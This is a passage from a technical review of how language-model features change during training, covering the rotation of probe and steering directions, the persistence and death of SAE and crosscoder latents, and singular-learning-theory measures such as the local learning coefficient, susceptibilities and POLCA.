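Both kinds of rotation matter to anyone who wants to reuse a direction. A linear probe reads a property along a fixed direction, and a steering vector changes the model's behaviour by adding a fixed direction to its activations. If the feature's direction rotates away from the probe's, the separation the probe measures shrinks in proportion to the cosine of the angle between them.

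For example, suppose two classes of text differ by three standard deviations along a feature's direction, with equal noise in every direction. The table gives the probe's AUC, which is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The last column gives the part of a steering vector of length 1 that now points away from the feature.

| Feature has turned by | Cosine | Probe's AUC | Off-target part of steering vector |
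|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| 35° | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| 44° | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| 73° | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A probe can therefore still work after a feature's direction rotates substantially, though its cutoff may need adjusting, since AUC measures only the ranking. Steering is riskier because the off-target part grows quickly and can disturb other features. When McCann moved steering vectors between Pythia-70M seeds without alignment, they changed the output distribution 1.8 to 10 times as much as in their original model.

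Steering within a single run has worked better than this suggests. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) extracted directions for four traits, including "evil" and "sycophantic", from 17 pretraining checkpoints of Ai2's OLMo-3-7B. Each direction is the average activation on text that expresses the trait minus the average on text that expresses its opposite. The earliest usable directions came from about 0.22% of the way through pretraining and had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. They still steered the final pretrained model and the chat models Ai2 trained from it, although directions from later checkpoints generally had stronger effects.

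A cosine of 0.3 is far above chance in a model of this size. More than one direction may increase a trait, so part of the off-target component in the table could still increase it. In a second model, Apertus-8B, directions for most traits transferred similarly, but "evil" directions from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the chat model.

These experiments can't test the turn around step 1,000 because the method needs a model that can write coherent text. The earliest usable OLMo-3 checkpoint comes after roughly 12 billion tokens, while Pythia reaches step 1,000 after 2.1 billion.

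*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun et al., 2026) provides the closest test for probes. The probes predict from OLMo-3-7B's activations whether the model will answer a question correctly. One probe, a small transformer that takes activations from every layer as input, was trained at step 200,000. It had an AUC of 0.764 at that checkpoint and 0.751 at the last one, more than 1.2 million steps later. The same kind of probe trained at step 1.4 million did only slightly better on the last checkpoint, with an AUC of 0.778. On Apertus-8B, the earliest probe's AUC fell from 0.781 to 0.743.

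The score of a different design, which makes small trained changes to the model's weights, fell from 0.674 to 0.568 on OLMo-3. Liu and colleagues suggest that these changes become outdated as the weights shift, while the mapping from activations to correctness stays the same throughout training.

The evidence doesn't fully support the second part of that explanation. A probe could do well by detecting which kinds of question are hard, a property of the text that changes little between checkpoints. When Liu and colleagues added noise to the weights at step 800,000, the model's average score fell from 0.50 to 0.29, but the probe's predicted average fell only from 0.52 to 0.46. Its ranking of questions remained almost as accurate. The probe was evidently much better at distinguishing between questions than at detecting changes in the model. The simple linear probe had an AUC of just 0.58 on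 its own checkpoint, so the study provides little evidence about how rotation affects linear probes.

Linear probes transfer well after pretraining, when directions turn less. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes to distinguish safe from unsafe requests in four base models, then applied them unchanged to models derived from those four. The direction had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUC changed by no more than 0.053 on either test set and sometimes improved. *Represented but misread* (2026) likewise found little loss when moving probes between base and post-trained models if the probes were applied to the text itself, but more loss at the position where the model forms its answer.

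No one has yet plotted a linear probe's AUC at successive pretraining checkpoints against the angle its direction has rotated, with and without Procrustes alignment. Pythia's checkpoints would allow this from step 0. Until someone does it, retraining the probe at each checkpoint is safest. If labelled examples are scarce, one can fit the rotation between checkpoints on a batch of ordinary text and apply it to the old probe. This corrects only for movement that the features share, so the result still needs checking against some labelled examples at the new checkpoint.

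## Which features persist, split, merge or vanish

A feature that has rotated still exists, so a study needs a rule for deciding whether a feature survived that doesn't require its direction to stay fixed. All such rules apply to the dictionary's latents, so a change in the dictionary can alter the result even if the model stays the same.

| Event | Usual rule | What can imitate it |
|---|---|---|
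| Persistence | The decoder norm stays above a threshold, or the latent has a match at each later checkpoint | One latent covering two successive features that fire on the same tokens |
| Splitting | Several later latents divide the tokens of one earlier latent | A wider dictionary or a different random seed |
| Merging | One later latent covers the tokens of several earlier ones | A narrower dictionary or a different random seed |
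| Absorption | A general latent stops firing where a more specific one fires | The sparsity penalty alone |
| Death | The norm falls below a threshold, or no later latent matches | A failed match, a split or too little SAE training |

One-to-one matching can't represent a merger, because it pairs the merged latent with only one of its predecessors and counts the others as vanished. The evidence for merging in language models therefore comes mostly from the overlap between languages in BLOOM, described earlier.

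### Splitting and absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, test for splitting with a labelled property, such as whether a token starts with L. They train a classifier on the one latent that best predicts the property, then on the best two. If adding the second latent raises the score sharply, the two probably share the feature. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, one latent fired on tokens starting with a capital L and another on tokens with a lowercase l. Over a training run, a feature would appear to split if the classifier needed only one latent at an early checkpoint but two at a later checkpoint. It would take several SAEs per checkpoint to show that the difference wasn't chance.

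Absorption is harder to notice. In another of the Gemma SAEs, a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead, and its decoder vector included a small component of the "starts with S" direction. Removing the "short" latent made the model worse at naming the word's first letter, but this effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues first removed that component from the latent's decoder vector.

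This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Let the general feature have direction $p$ and the specific one direction $c$, where $p$ and $c$ are perpendicular unit vectors. Both features are present on the word "short". Two separate latents add $1 + 1 = 2$ to an L1 penalty that includes decoder norms. A single latent with decoder vector $p + c$ reconstructs the activation equally well but adds only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four known features. An SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorbed one of them when a second feature occurred only alongside it.

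Suppose a model learns a "starts with S" feature at step 2,000 and a "short" feature at step 20,000. The first feature hasn't changed, but its latent in a later SAE may stop firing on "short". If more specific latents eventually take over more than three quarters of that latent's squared activation, its correlation with the original latent falls below 0.5, and the feature would count as dead under Stecher and colleagues' rule.

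In a crosscoder, absorption would distort the dates of the specific feature instead. Because a latent's firing pattern is largely shared across checkpoints, the general latent would stay off on "short" even before the specific feature existed. The "short" latent would have to supply $p$ at the early checkpoints and $p + c$ at the later ones. It would appear to form at step 2,000 and later rotate by 45 degrees, although the model learned the specific feature at step 20,000. Nobody has checked how often this happens.

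### Lifetimes in the crosscoder

Ge and colleagues measure a latent's lifetime as the number of checkpoints at which its decoder norm is above 0.3. In Pythia-160M, most emergent latents last for more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. Most of the checkpoints come early in the run, so this percentage can differ from the percentage of training steps.

| Latent present from | Checkpoints | Share of checkpoints | Share of training steps |
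|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 to 9,000 | 20 | 63% | 6% |
| Step 1,000 to the end | 21 | 66% | 99% |
| Step 34,000 to the end | 9 | 28% | 76% |

A latent can therefore have a short lifetime because it formed late, even if it never vanished. A latent that first passes the threshold at step 1,000 can appear in at most 21 checkpoints. It needs 20 to exceed 60%, so it can be missing from only one later checkpoint. Given the result, most emergent latents evidently form early and then persist.

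The fixed threshold hides partial decline. A latent whose norm drops from 3 to 0.31 still counts as present, while one that drops from 0.35 to 0.29 counts as gone. The lifetime measure also treats a split as a death, so each of the three successive latents for repeated text has a short lifetime. It would be better to join latents that look like parts of a split, then measure the share of training steps after formation in which each resulting latent keeps at least half its peak norm.

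### About 50 long-lasting latents

Stecher and colleagues call a latent persistent if its lineage is stable at four or more of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 persistent latents in Pythia-160M, 73% of which were present by step 1,000, and 49 in Pythia-410M, 59% of which were present by then.

The early dates are partly a result of the rule. Only three of the six checkpoints come after step 40,000, so a latent that first appears later than that can't qualify. Stecher and colleagues report that stricter rules strengthen the result, with 86% of latents present by step 1,000 if they require five checkpoints and 100% if they require six. But the 100% is guaranteed, because a latent present at all six checkpoints must be present at the first. The counts are more informative. In Pythia-160M, 37 of the long-lasting latents were present at step 1,000, and 37 were present at all six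 checkpoints, so every long-lasting latent present by step 1,000 lasted until the end.

Latents that fire broadly are much more likely to survive. Stecher and colleagues divided the latents at step 1,000 into quarters by how broadly they fired. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the broadest quarter survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest. In Pythia-410M, the figures were 38% and 0.4%.

These percentages seem too high given the size of the long-lasting group. Pythia-160M had 3,198 live latents at step 1,000, so 43% of the broadest quarter would be about 340 survivors. All of them should satisfy the persistence rule, but the group contains only 37. The appendix lists further criteria, including that a latent's firing pattern must contain those of many others, which may explain some of the gap. Otherwise, the survival figures must use a smaller starting set or a looser definition.

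### Do narrow features really die?

The 72-fold difference in survival may also exaggerate how differently broad and narrow latents behave, because it compounds over the five transitions between step 1,000 and the end. If the chance of a match is the same at each transition, that chance is 84% for broad latents, of which 43% survive, and 36% for narrow latents, of which 0.6% survive. If two SAEs trained on the *same* checkpoint matched only 36% of their narrow latents, nearly all the narrow latents would seem to vanish over five transitions even in a model that had stopped changing.

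A match rate that low is plausible. Paulo and Belrose found 42% overlap between seeds with a different measure and much more SAE training. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues classed 52% of latents as stable, with a close match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% as unstable, with a close match in at most 5%. The stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, and the unstable ones on 0.18%. Both averages are below the 0.5% minimum that Stecher and colleagues set for a live latent, so their study leaves out many rare latents that an SAE can reproduce.

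Longer SAE training makes latents more stable up to a point, but about 8% of the GPT-2 latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* measured the effect of much smaller budgets by comparing SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a single latent in the other SAE.

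| SAE training tokens | Shared latents, BatchTopK | Shared latents, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The language model was identical in every comparison, and the SAEs reconstructed its activations well at all three training budgets. Even the smallest budget was about 20 times what Stecher and colleagues used for their Pythia-160M SAEs. The match percentages may also be higher than they would be for SAEs with different starting weights. In two of the three example pairs in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, the matched latents have the same index, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same weights. Stecher and colleagues matched firing patterns with a lower threshold, so the percentages don't apply directly to their results, but a budget as small as theirs could easily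 make features seem to vanish when the model still has them.

Feature deaths in the first 1,000 steps are especially uncertain. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply and most latents were unstable. Many step-0 latents might therefore have no match even in a second SAE trained at step 0.

A failing dictionary can also produce many deaths late in training. Stecher and colleagues, again counting pairs of a latent and a token, found 366,000 deaths after step 10,000 in Pythia-160M but 136,000 in the larger Pythia-410M. They attribute the smaller model's higher count to the collapse in its last layer.

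The missing same-checkpoint baseline would have to be measured separately for each quartile of firing breadth. Until then, the evidence that broad features persist is much stronger than the evidence that narrow features vanish.

### Predicting survival and building a hierarchy

Stecher and colleagues trained a logistic regression on latents' firing patterns at step 1,000 to predict which latents would belong to the long-lasting group. Its AUC was 0.80 for Pythia-160M and 0.83 for Pythia-410M.

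This ranking is of limited use for finding long-lasting latents because they are so rare. In Pythia-160M, only 4 of the 37 highest-ranked latents were long-lasting. That is 9 times better than chance, but finding 17 of the 37 long-lasting latents would mean inspecting 370 candidates. Most of the ranking's predictive power comes from how broadly latents fire. If narrow latents fail to match for reasons unrelated to the model, the regression is partly predicting which latents the SAEs can reproduce.

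They also arranged latents in a hierarchy by containment. If $T_u$ is the set of tokens on which latent $u$ fires, the share of a narrower latent $v$ that $u$ contains is

$$\frac{|T_u \cap T_v|}{|T_v|}.$$

For example, if $v$ fires on 200 tokens and $u$ also fires on 180 of them, the share is 0.9. A link from $u$ to $v$ requires a high share, with the threshold chosen to allow only about ten links by chance, and must reappear when the tokens are resampled. By the end of training, 1,535 of Pythia-160M's 2,408 live latents (64%) could be reached by following links from the 51 long-lasting latents, counting those 51 themselves.

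A chain of links doesn't guarantee that the first feature contains the last. Suppose feature A fires on 80 of the 100 tokens where B fires, and B fires on 16 of the 20 tokens where C fires. Those 16 could all be among the 20 B tokens where A doesn't fire, so A and C may never fire together.

Coverage, the share of live latents that belong to the hierarchy, rose from 31% at step 1,000 to 64% at the end, but about half of that rise came from a fall in the number of live latents. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, when that half occurred, the hierarchy grew only from 1,396 to 1,415 latents, while the total number of live latents fell from 3,115 to 2,295. Most of the missing latents were in the last layer, where the SAE failed. This part of the rise is therefore little evidence for Stecher and colleagues' claim that long-lasting latents "recruit" later ones.

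The paper checks whether absorption could explain the hierarchy, but the check can't rule it out. For 99.6% of the links among long-lasting latents, the two latents shared fewer than half of their top eight tokens, which the paper presents as evidence against absorption. Absorption would itself produce low overlap, because the general latent stops firing where the specific one fires.

### Removing the long-lasting latents together

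Removing latents one at a time showed no difference in importance between broad and narrow ones, but such tests miss latents that can back each other up. Stecher and colleagues therefore removed whole groups at once from all four layers. The table gives the resulting increases in prediction loss in nats, calculated as in their transplant test, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Group removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
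|---|---|---|
| Long-lasting latents | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Latents at a similar level of the hierarchy with shorter histories | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Latents that contain no others | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

The groups were about the same size. In Pythia-160M, the intervals for the first two groups overlap considerably, but the groups may still differ in importance. Both were tested on the same text, so the difference between them could be estimated more precisely than either figure. An interval for that difference would settle the question. Pythia-410M shows a clear gap, which also appeared in repeat analyses with other seeds.

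However, in Pythia-410M, latents at the bottom of the hierarchy mattered more than the comparison group higher up, so a high position doesn't make a latent important in general. Stecher and colleagues report a 91-fold gap between long-lasting and bottom-level latents in Pythia-160M, but they got that figure by dividing 0.90 by a number indistinguishable from zero. The same ratio in Pythia-410M is about 2.

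In Pythia-160M, the long-lasting latents that are hard to interpret account for nearly all of the group's importance, measured by how much the loss rises when latents are removed. An automated labeller gave 32 of the 51 long-lasting latents reasonably confident descriptions, such as discourse markers or word endings. Removing those 32 together raised the loss by 0.001 nats. Removing the other 19 raised it by 0.91 nats, though with a wide interval of 0.06 to 2.55. Those 19 respond to things like fragments of multi-byte characters, the symbol that replaces unreadable text, and HTML separators.

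Massive activations could be part of the explanation. At the final checkpoint of Pythia-160M, the largest single coordinate in layer 5 was 290, while the average activation vector had a length of 17.8. The 19 latents could therefore include the seed-dependent ones that Delisle and Tan warn about. Repeating the joint removal without latents aligned with the dominant direction would test this.

### Features that move between layers

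A feature can also seem to vanish because it has become clearer at another layer. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues tracked this in a small 12-layer image classifier over 300 training epochs (*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, 2026). They trained SAEs on the activations of the classification token at many combinations of layer and checkpoint.

For each latent, they looked for the same firing pattern at every other layer and checkpoint, both by applying the original SAE there and by searching for the best match in the SAE trained there. They kept the higher of the two scores, since the first method fails if the feature rotates and the second fails if the new SAE misses it. They then calculated the average layer at which the pattern was detectable at each checkpoint, and counted a latent as migrating if that average shifted by more than one layer over its active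 period.

Latents moved between layers mostly early in training, and mostly towards the input. In the most affected regions, the average shift was about 2.5 layers. Movement towards the output was rare, affecting at most 4% of latents from any starting point. Deep layers settled first. Latents from early layers often lasted a long time but changed layers, while those found in middle and deep layers early in training tended to be short-lived.

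If the layer where a feature is clearest shifts from 8 to 6 during training, a tracker that reads only layer 8 could count a false death, and one that reads only layer 6 would count a false birth. The false birth should be more common, because whatever layer 6 adds to the residual stream stays there unless later layers cancel it. A feature that shifts to a later layer would cause a clearer false death at the layer it leaves.

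The size of the effect is uncertain. The search takes the best of 960 latents, so an unrelated latent can sometimes score well. Järve and colleagues also set each latent's detection threshold at half its second-highest score, so even a poorly matched latent gets a path through the layers. An image classifier trained on labels may also behave differently from a language model. Ge and colleagues trained a separate crosscoder on each of the 12 layers of Pythia-160M, so a first check would be whether latents that fade at one layer have firing patterns that closely match those of latents at neighbouring layers.

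### Lost, or only read differently?

Performance on a task can fall because the model no longer represents a feature well, or because later layers no longer read it correctly. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* separates these cases for networks that learn one task after another. It measures how well a layer represents a feature by the feature's capacity, which Elhage and colleagues call dimensionality. A feature loses capacity if its vector turns towards other features' vectors (overlap) or shrinks while overlapping with them (fading). If the vector moves but the feature keeps its capacity, later layers can recover the feature by adjusting their weights.

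Take two features with vectors $A = (1, 0)$ and $B = (0.6, 0.8)$. A's capacity is $1/(1+0.36) = 0.74$. If A shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to $0.25/(0.25+0.36) = 0.41$. If B were perpendicular to A, A's capacity would be 1 at either length.

A linear readout can recover a feature perfectly even when it overlaps with others, contrary to the paper's claim that the feature must be perpendicular to all of them. In the example, reading with the vector $(1, -0.75)$ recovers the original A exactly and ignores B. Overlap limits the readout when there are more features than dimensions, because one vector generally can't cancel all the other features.

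The theory predicts that features a new task never activates receive no gradient and do not change, unless weight decay shrinks them. Features that are active but irrelevant to the new task are at greater risk. Data is normally mixed throughout pretraining, so useful features keep receiving gradients that maintain them. This may be why so few of the emergent latents in Ge and colleagues' crosscoder disappear.

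In a small experiment, the researchers trained a vision transformer on five pairs of image classes in sequence and fitted a crosscoder to the five resulting models. Accuracy on earlier pairs fell. They then built new classifiers from the current decoder vectors of each pair's original latents, which should restore accuracy if the only problem was an outdated readout. This restored accuracy only for the first pair, so they conclude that accuracy fell mainly because the features had faded. A classifier retrained on the current activations would be a stronger test, because one built from decoder vectors can fail even if the activations still contain the information. In earlier layers, the features gained capacity during training.

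For language models, the probes that Ge and colleagues trained at every checkpoint come close to that stronger test. A newly trained probe can follow a feature that has rotated, and it doesn't depend on how later layers use the activations. Probe error was generally higher where the decoder norm was low, so the slow decline of initialization latents probably reflects some real loss of readable token information at that layer. But the reported correlation is an average over all latents, so confirming this would require the probe errors for initialization latents alone.

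## Loss-landscape stages and how they compare with feature timelines

Most of the dates in the preceding sections come from dictionaries, and many would change with a different dictionary. Other research dates changes in a model without decomposing its activations. It draws on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many weight settings compute the same function. Researchers shift a checkpoint's weights slightly in many directions and measure how much the loss rises.

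### The local learning coefficient

Suppose a checkpoint's weights $w^*$ are at a local minimum of the loss, and consider all the nearby weights whose loss is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of that minimum. Their volume $V(\epsilon)$ shrinks as the tolerance falls. The local learning coefficient (LLC), written $\lambda$, is the exponent that sets how fast:

$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\epsilon)^{m-1}.$$

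Here $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a whole number that equals 1 in the simplest cases. With a single weight $w$ and a minimum at zero, the volume is the length of the range of $w$ where the loss stays below $\epsilon$.

| Loss | Length of the low-loss range | LLC | Effect of a tolerance 10,000 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | $2\epsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 | 100 times shorter |
| $100w^2$ | $0.2\epsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 | 100 times shorter |
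| $w^4$ | $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 | 10 times shorter |
| 0 (the weight has no effect) | the whole range | 0 | no change |

The LLC measures degeneracy, and a lower coefficient means the weights have more freedom to move without raising the loss. The first two rows have the same coefficient because the LLC doesn't measure how steep the valley is. If $d$ weights each contribute a separate squared term to the loss, the coefficient is $d/2$. A neural network's coefficient can be much lower, because many changes to its weights cancel out or do nothing.

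The coefficient also measures complexity, meaning how much information it takes to specify the model. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, prove that with $n$ data points, the extra code length needed to describe a good enough setting of the weights grows as $\lambda\log n$. They also compare estimated coefficients with compressibility at checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and find that checkpoints with higher coefficients could be compressed less. For quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, the relationship was linear over much of training.

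### The trade-off between loss and complexity

Bayesian inference weighs the fit of a solution against its complexity. With $n$ data points, a region around $w^*$ gets a probability proportional to $e^{-nL}$, where $L$ is the loss there, multiplied by the volume of weights that fit the data about equally well. Those are the weights within about $1/n$ of the minimum loss, and their volume is roughly proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$. The negative logarithm of the product is the free energy,

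$$F \approx nL+\lambda\log n,$$

and the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable.

If a simple solution has loss 0.50 and coefficient 10, and a complex one has loss 0.49 and coefficient 30, the complex solution has an advantage of $0.01n$ from its better fit and a penalty of $20\log n$ for its complexity. These are equal when $n = 2{,}000\log n$, at about $n = 19{,}800$.

| Data points | Free energy, simple solution | Free energy, complex solution |
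|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,092 | 5,176 |
| 19,800 | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| 50,000 | 25,108 | 24,825 |

The switch is abrupt, from odds of more than 1,100 to 1 for the simple solution at 19,000 data points to about 57,000 to 1 for the complex one at 21,000.

The formula is only an analogy for real training runs. It can't predict when they will change, because gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference and $n$ counts data points rather than training steps. In the toy model's polygon transitions, the loss fell while the coefficient rose, and researchers look for a similar pattern in language models.

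### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can compute these volumes directly for a network with millions of weights. The standard estimator instead samples weights near the checkpoint, with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-n\beta L_n(w)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Big),$$

where $L_n$ is the loss on the data, $\beta$ (the inverse temperature) sets how strongly the sampler avoids high loss, and $\gamma$ (the localization strength) ties it to the checkpoint. The estimate is the average rise in loss, rescaled:

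$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\overline{L_n(w)}-L_n(w^*)\big).$$

For the loss $w^2$ without localization, the average rise is $1/(2n\beta)$, which gives the correct value, 1/2. For $w^4$ it is $1/(4n\beta)$, which gives 1/4. The sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), takes small gradient steps and adds random noise to each one.

### Five stages in a small language model

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied this to a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters and no MLPs, trained for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile. They smoothed the curve of estimated coefficients and calculated its slope against the logarithm of the training step. They placed a stage boundary wherever the slope reached zero or came close enough to zero at a local low point. The boundaries are therefore plateaus,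 or brief pauses between periods of change.

| Stage | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predictions approached bigram statistics |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | The model learned common multigrams (sequences of three or four tokens) and began to use position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads formed |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and earlier text began to help prediction |
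| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change |

Some of these changes fall close to the stage boundaries. The model's predictions were closest to the bigram frequencies near step 900, when they scored only 0.3 nats above the lowest possible score. Removing the position vectors made almost no difference to the loss before that step and a growing difference afterwards. All five training runs with different seeds showed the first four stages, although in three of them the last stage split further.

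Other changes span more than one stage. Attention to the previous token was already rising in LM2, and the heads that would form the induction circuit began to connect in the same stage. Hoogland and colleagues also found the boundaries first and then looked for measures that changed between them. They don't estimate how many of the matches arose by chance, though some will in a model where many things change. The position of a boundary also depends on the smoothing, the checkpoint spacing and how close to zero the slope must be to count as a boundary.

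The coefficient fell during LM3, while previous-token heads were forming, so increases in the coefficient can't be used to count new features. Hoogland and colleagues saw longer declines in a second transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, that learned to solve regression problems from examples in its input. The declines spanned two stages in which many weights in the final normalization layer went to zero. The model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones.

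### What the sampler settings do to the curve

The definition of the LLC assumes a local minimum, but a checkpoint from the middle of training is rarely at one. If the loss still has gradient $g$ at the checkpoint, the sampler drifts downhill, which in the simplest case subtracts $(n\beta g)^2/\gamma$ from the estimate. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) lists settings of $n\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 300$ for Pythia-6.9B. With these settings, a gradient of 1 subtracts 0.33. With $\gamma = 30$ it would subtract 3.3, and a large enough gradient would give a negative coefficient, which is impossible in theory. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training as long as the localization ($\gamma$) was strong enough.

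Strong localization causes a different error. For a single weight with loss $aw^2$, the estimator gives

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{n\beta a}{2n\beta a+\gamma}.$$

The true coefficient is 1/2 for any $a$. With the Pythia settings, the estimate is 0.03 for $a = 1$ and 0.43 for $a = 100$. The estimate therefore depends on steepness, and a change in the curve over training could mean that the valley got steeper rather than less degenerate. The regression transformer gives some evidence that the estimate doesn't only track steepness. During parts of that model's training, the estimated coefficient and the direct measures of curvature moved in opposite directions, and the curvature measures showed only one of the four stage boundaries.

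These errors make the absolute values hard to interpret. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), estimates for the same trained model changed in proportion to the logarithm of $\gamma$. Coefficients are comparable only between checkpoints measured with the same settings. But settings that work at the end of training can make the sampler diverge at earlier checkpoints, so researchers have to find one combination that works at every checkpoint.

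The choice of sampler also affects the results. *From Global to Local* (2025) compares plain SGLD with a version that adapts the step size for each weight. The adaptive version gave more consistent curves for attention heads across step sizes. When the step size was too large, the adaptive version failed outright, whereas plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number.

Hoogland and colleagues reused the same random noise at every checkpoint, which makes the curve smoother but hides some of the uncertainty. Anyone using the stage boundaries as dates should recompute the whole curve with different noise to see how far the boundaries move.

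The estimates for the 3-million-parameter model took about 200 hours on one A100 GPU. Using fewer sampling chains cut this to about 2 hours on a TPU for each additional run. Computation grows roughly in proportion to parameter count, so covering the same number of checkpoints for Pythia-160M with the original settings would take more than 10,000 GPU hours.

### Susceptibilities

The LLC is one number for the whole model. Susceptibilities break the same kind of measurement down by model component and by token. For a component $C$, such as an attention head, and a token $y$ that follows a context $x$, the susceptibility is

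$$\chi^C_{xy}=-\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\;\ell_{xy}(w)-L(w)\big].$$

Here $\phi_C$ is the rise in overall loss when only the weights of $C$ move, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that one token, and the covariance is over weights sampled near the checkpoint. Suppose the sampler finds two equally likely settings of a head's weights. One changes nothing, and the other raises the overall loss by 0.02 and the loss on "cat" by 0.5 more than that. The covariance is 0.0025, so the susceptibility is −0.0025. A negative value means damaging the head also damages this prediction, so the head probably supports it. A positive value means the head works against it.

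In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) calculated susceptibilities for the small model that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. The model has 16 attention heads, so each token in context gets a list of 16 susceptibilities, one per head. They mapped these lists at training steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900 using UMAP, which places similar items near each other.

At step 900, tokens of different kinds were mixed together on the map. By step 17,500 they had separated into bands, with word endings along one side and repeated word pairs, which an induction circuit can predict, along the other. The second-largest direction of variation separates these two groups, and its share of the variance among repeated pairs grew from 2.3% to 6.4% between steps 9,000 and 17,500. That interval covers nearly all of LM4, the stage in which induction heads formed, so the maps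 are consistent with the coefficient on induction.

The maps also showed a structure that the stage labels had missed, which Wang and colleagues call the spacing fin. It consists of spaces that follow other spaces, and it had separated from the main body of tokens by step 9,000. Tokens further out on the fin have more spaces before them, which suggests that the model had learned to count spaces. The fin joined the rest of the map at a second place sometime after step 17,500, so the model may have kept changing in LM5, the stage without an explanation. UMAP distorts large distances, though. The model's tokenizer also produces an unusual number of separate spaces, so other models may have no such fin.

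An experiment in *Patterning* (2026) makes it less likely that the fin is an artefact of the map. Reweighting particular tokens in the training data stunted the fin, and a similar change produced a new fin for delimiters such as brackets.

### Hidden transitions in the loss

Another way to get more detail is to split the loss itself. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, do this by example and by direction in weight space. Their method, POLCA, approximates the change in the loss on example $x$ that results from movement along direction $b$ as

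$$\langle b,\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle,$$

plus a correction for curvature, where $\theta_t$ are the weights at checkpoint $t$. If an example has gradient $(-2, 1)$ and the weights move by $(0.1, 0.1)$, its loss falls by 0.2 along the first direction and rises by 0.1 along the second. The ordinary loss curve shows only the net fall of 0.1. POLCA uses the directions in which the overall loss curves most sharply at successive checkpoints, and then groups examples whose loss changes at similar times along the same direction.

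Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested this on a 9-million-parameter transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the examples that require carrying a 1. In the purest group for carrying, only 51% of the examples involved a carry, compared with 97% using POLCA. About 36% of the POLCA groups, but none of the groups from ordinary loss curves, had their main transition after step 1,000, when the average loss had already levelled off.

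These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. POLCA forms separate groups for each of many directions, so it has more chances to produce one very pure group. The rule for dating a transition picks the point of greatest acceleration, so it gives a date even for a smooth curve. As printed, the rule also marks the end of a drop in the loss rather than its start, which matters when comparing its dates with feature births.

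In a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 retained directions had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss on noun phrases that rename something fell while the loss on similar phrases in lists rose. A crosscoder could test whether new latents form on those tokens at the same time. But POLCA needs frequent checkpoints (every 20 steps in the arithmetic experiment), and Pythia's are further apart than that after step 32.

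### Which patterns affect the coefficient

Feature births and changes in the LLC could coincide only if the coefficient responds to the patterns that features represent. To link the coefficient to these patterns theoretically, Chen and Murfet treat the probabilities of each continuation after each context as a large matrix and break it into modes using singular value decomposition. A mode pairs a set of contexts with the continuations likely to follow them. In a large sample of text, one of the strongest modes paired phrases such as "in response" and "in order" with the word "to".

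They prove that under certain conditions, an LLC estimate barely changes if the weaker modes are removed from the data. The bound on the change is roughly

$$\frac{n\beta\,Q A}{\gamma/(n\beta)-M}+2n\beta B.$$

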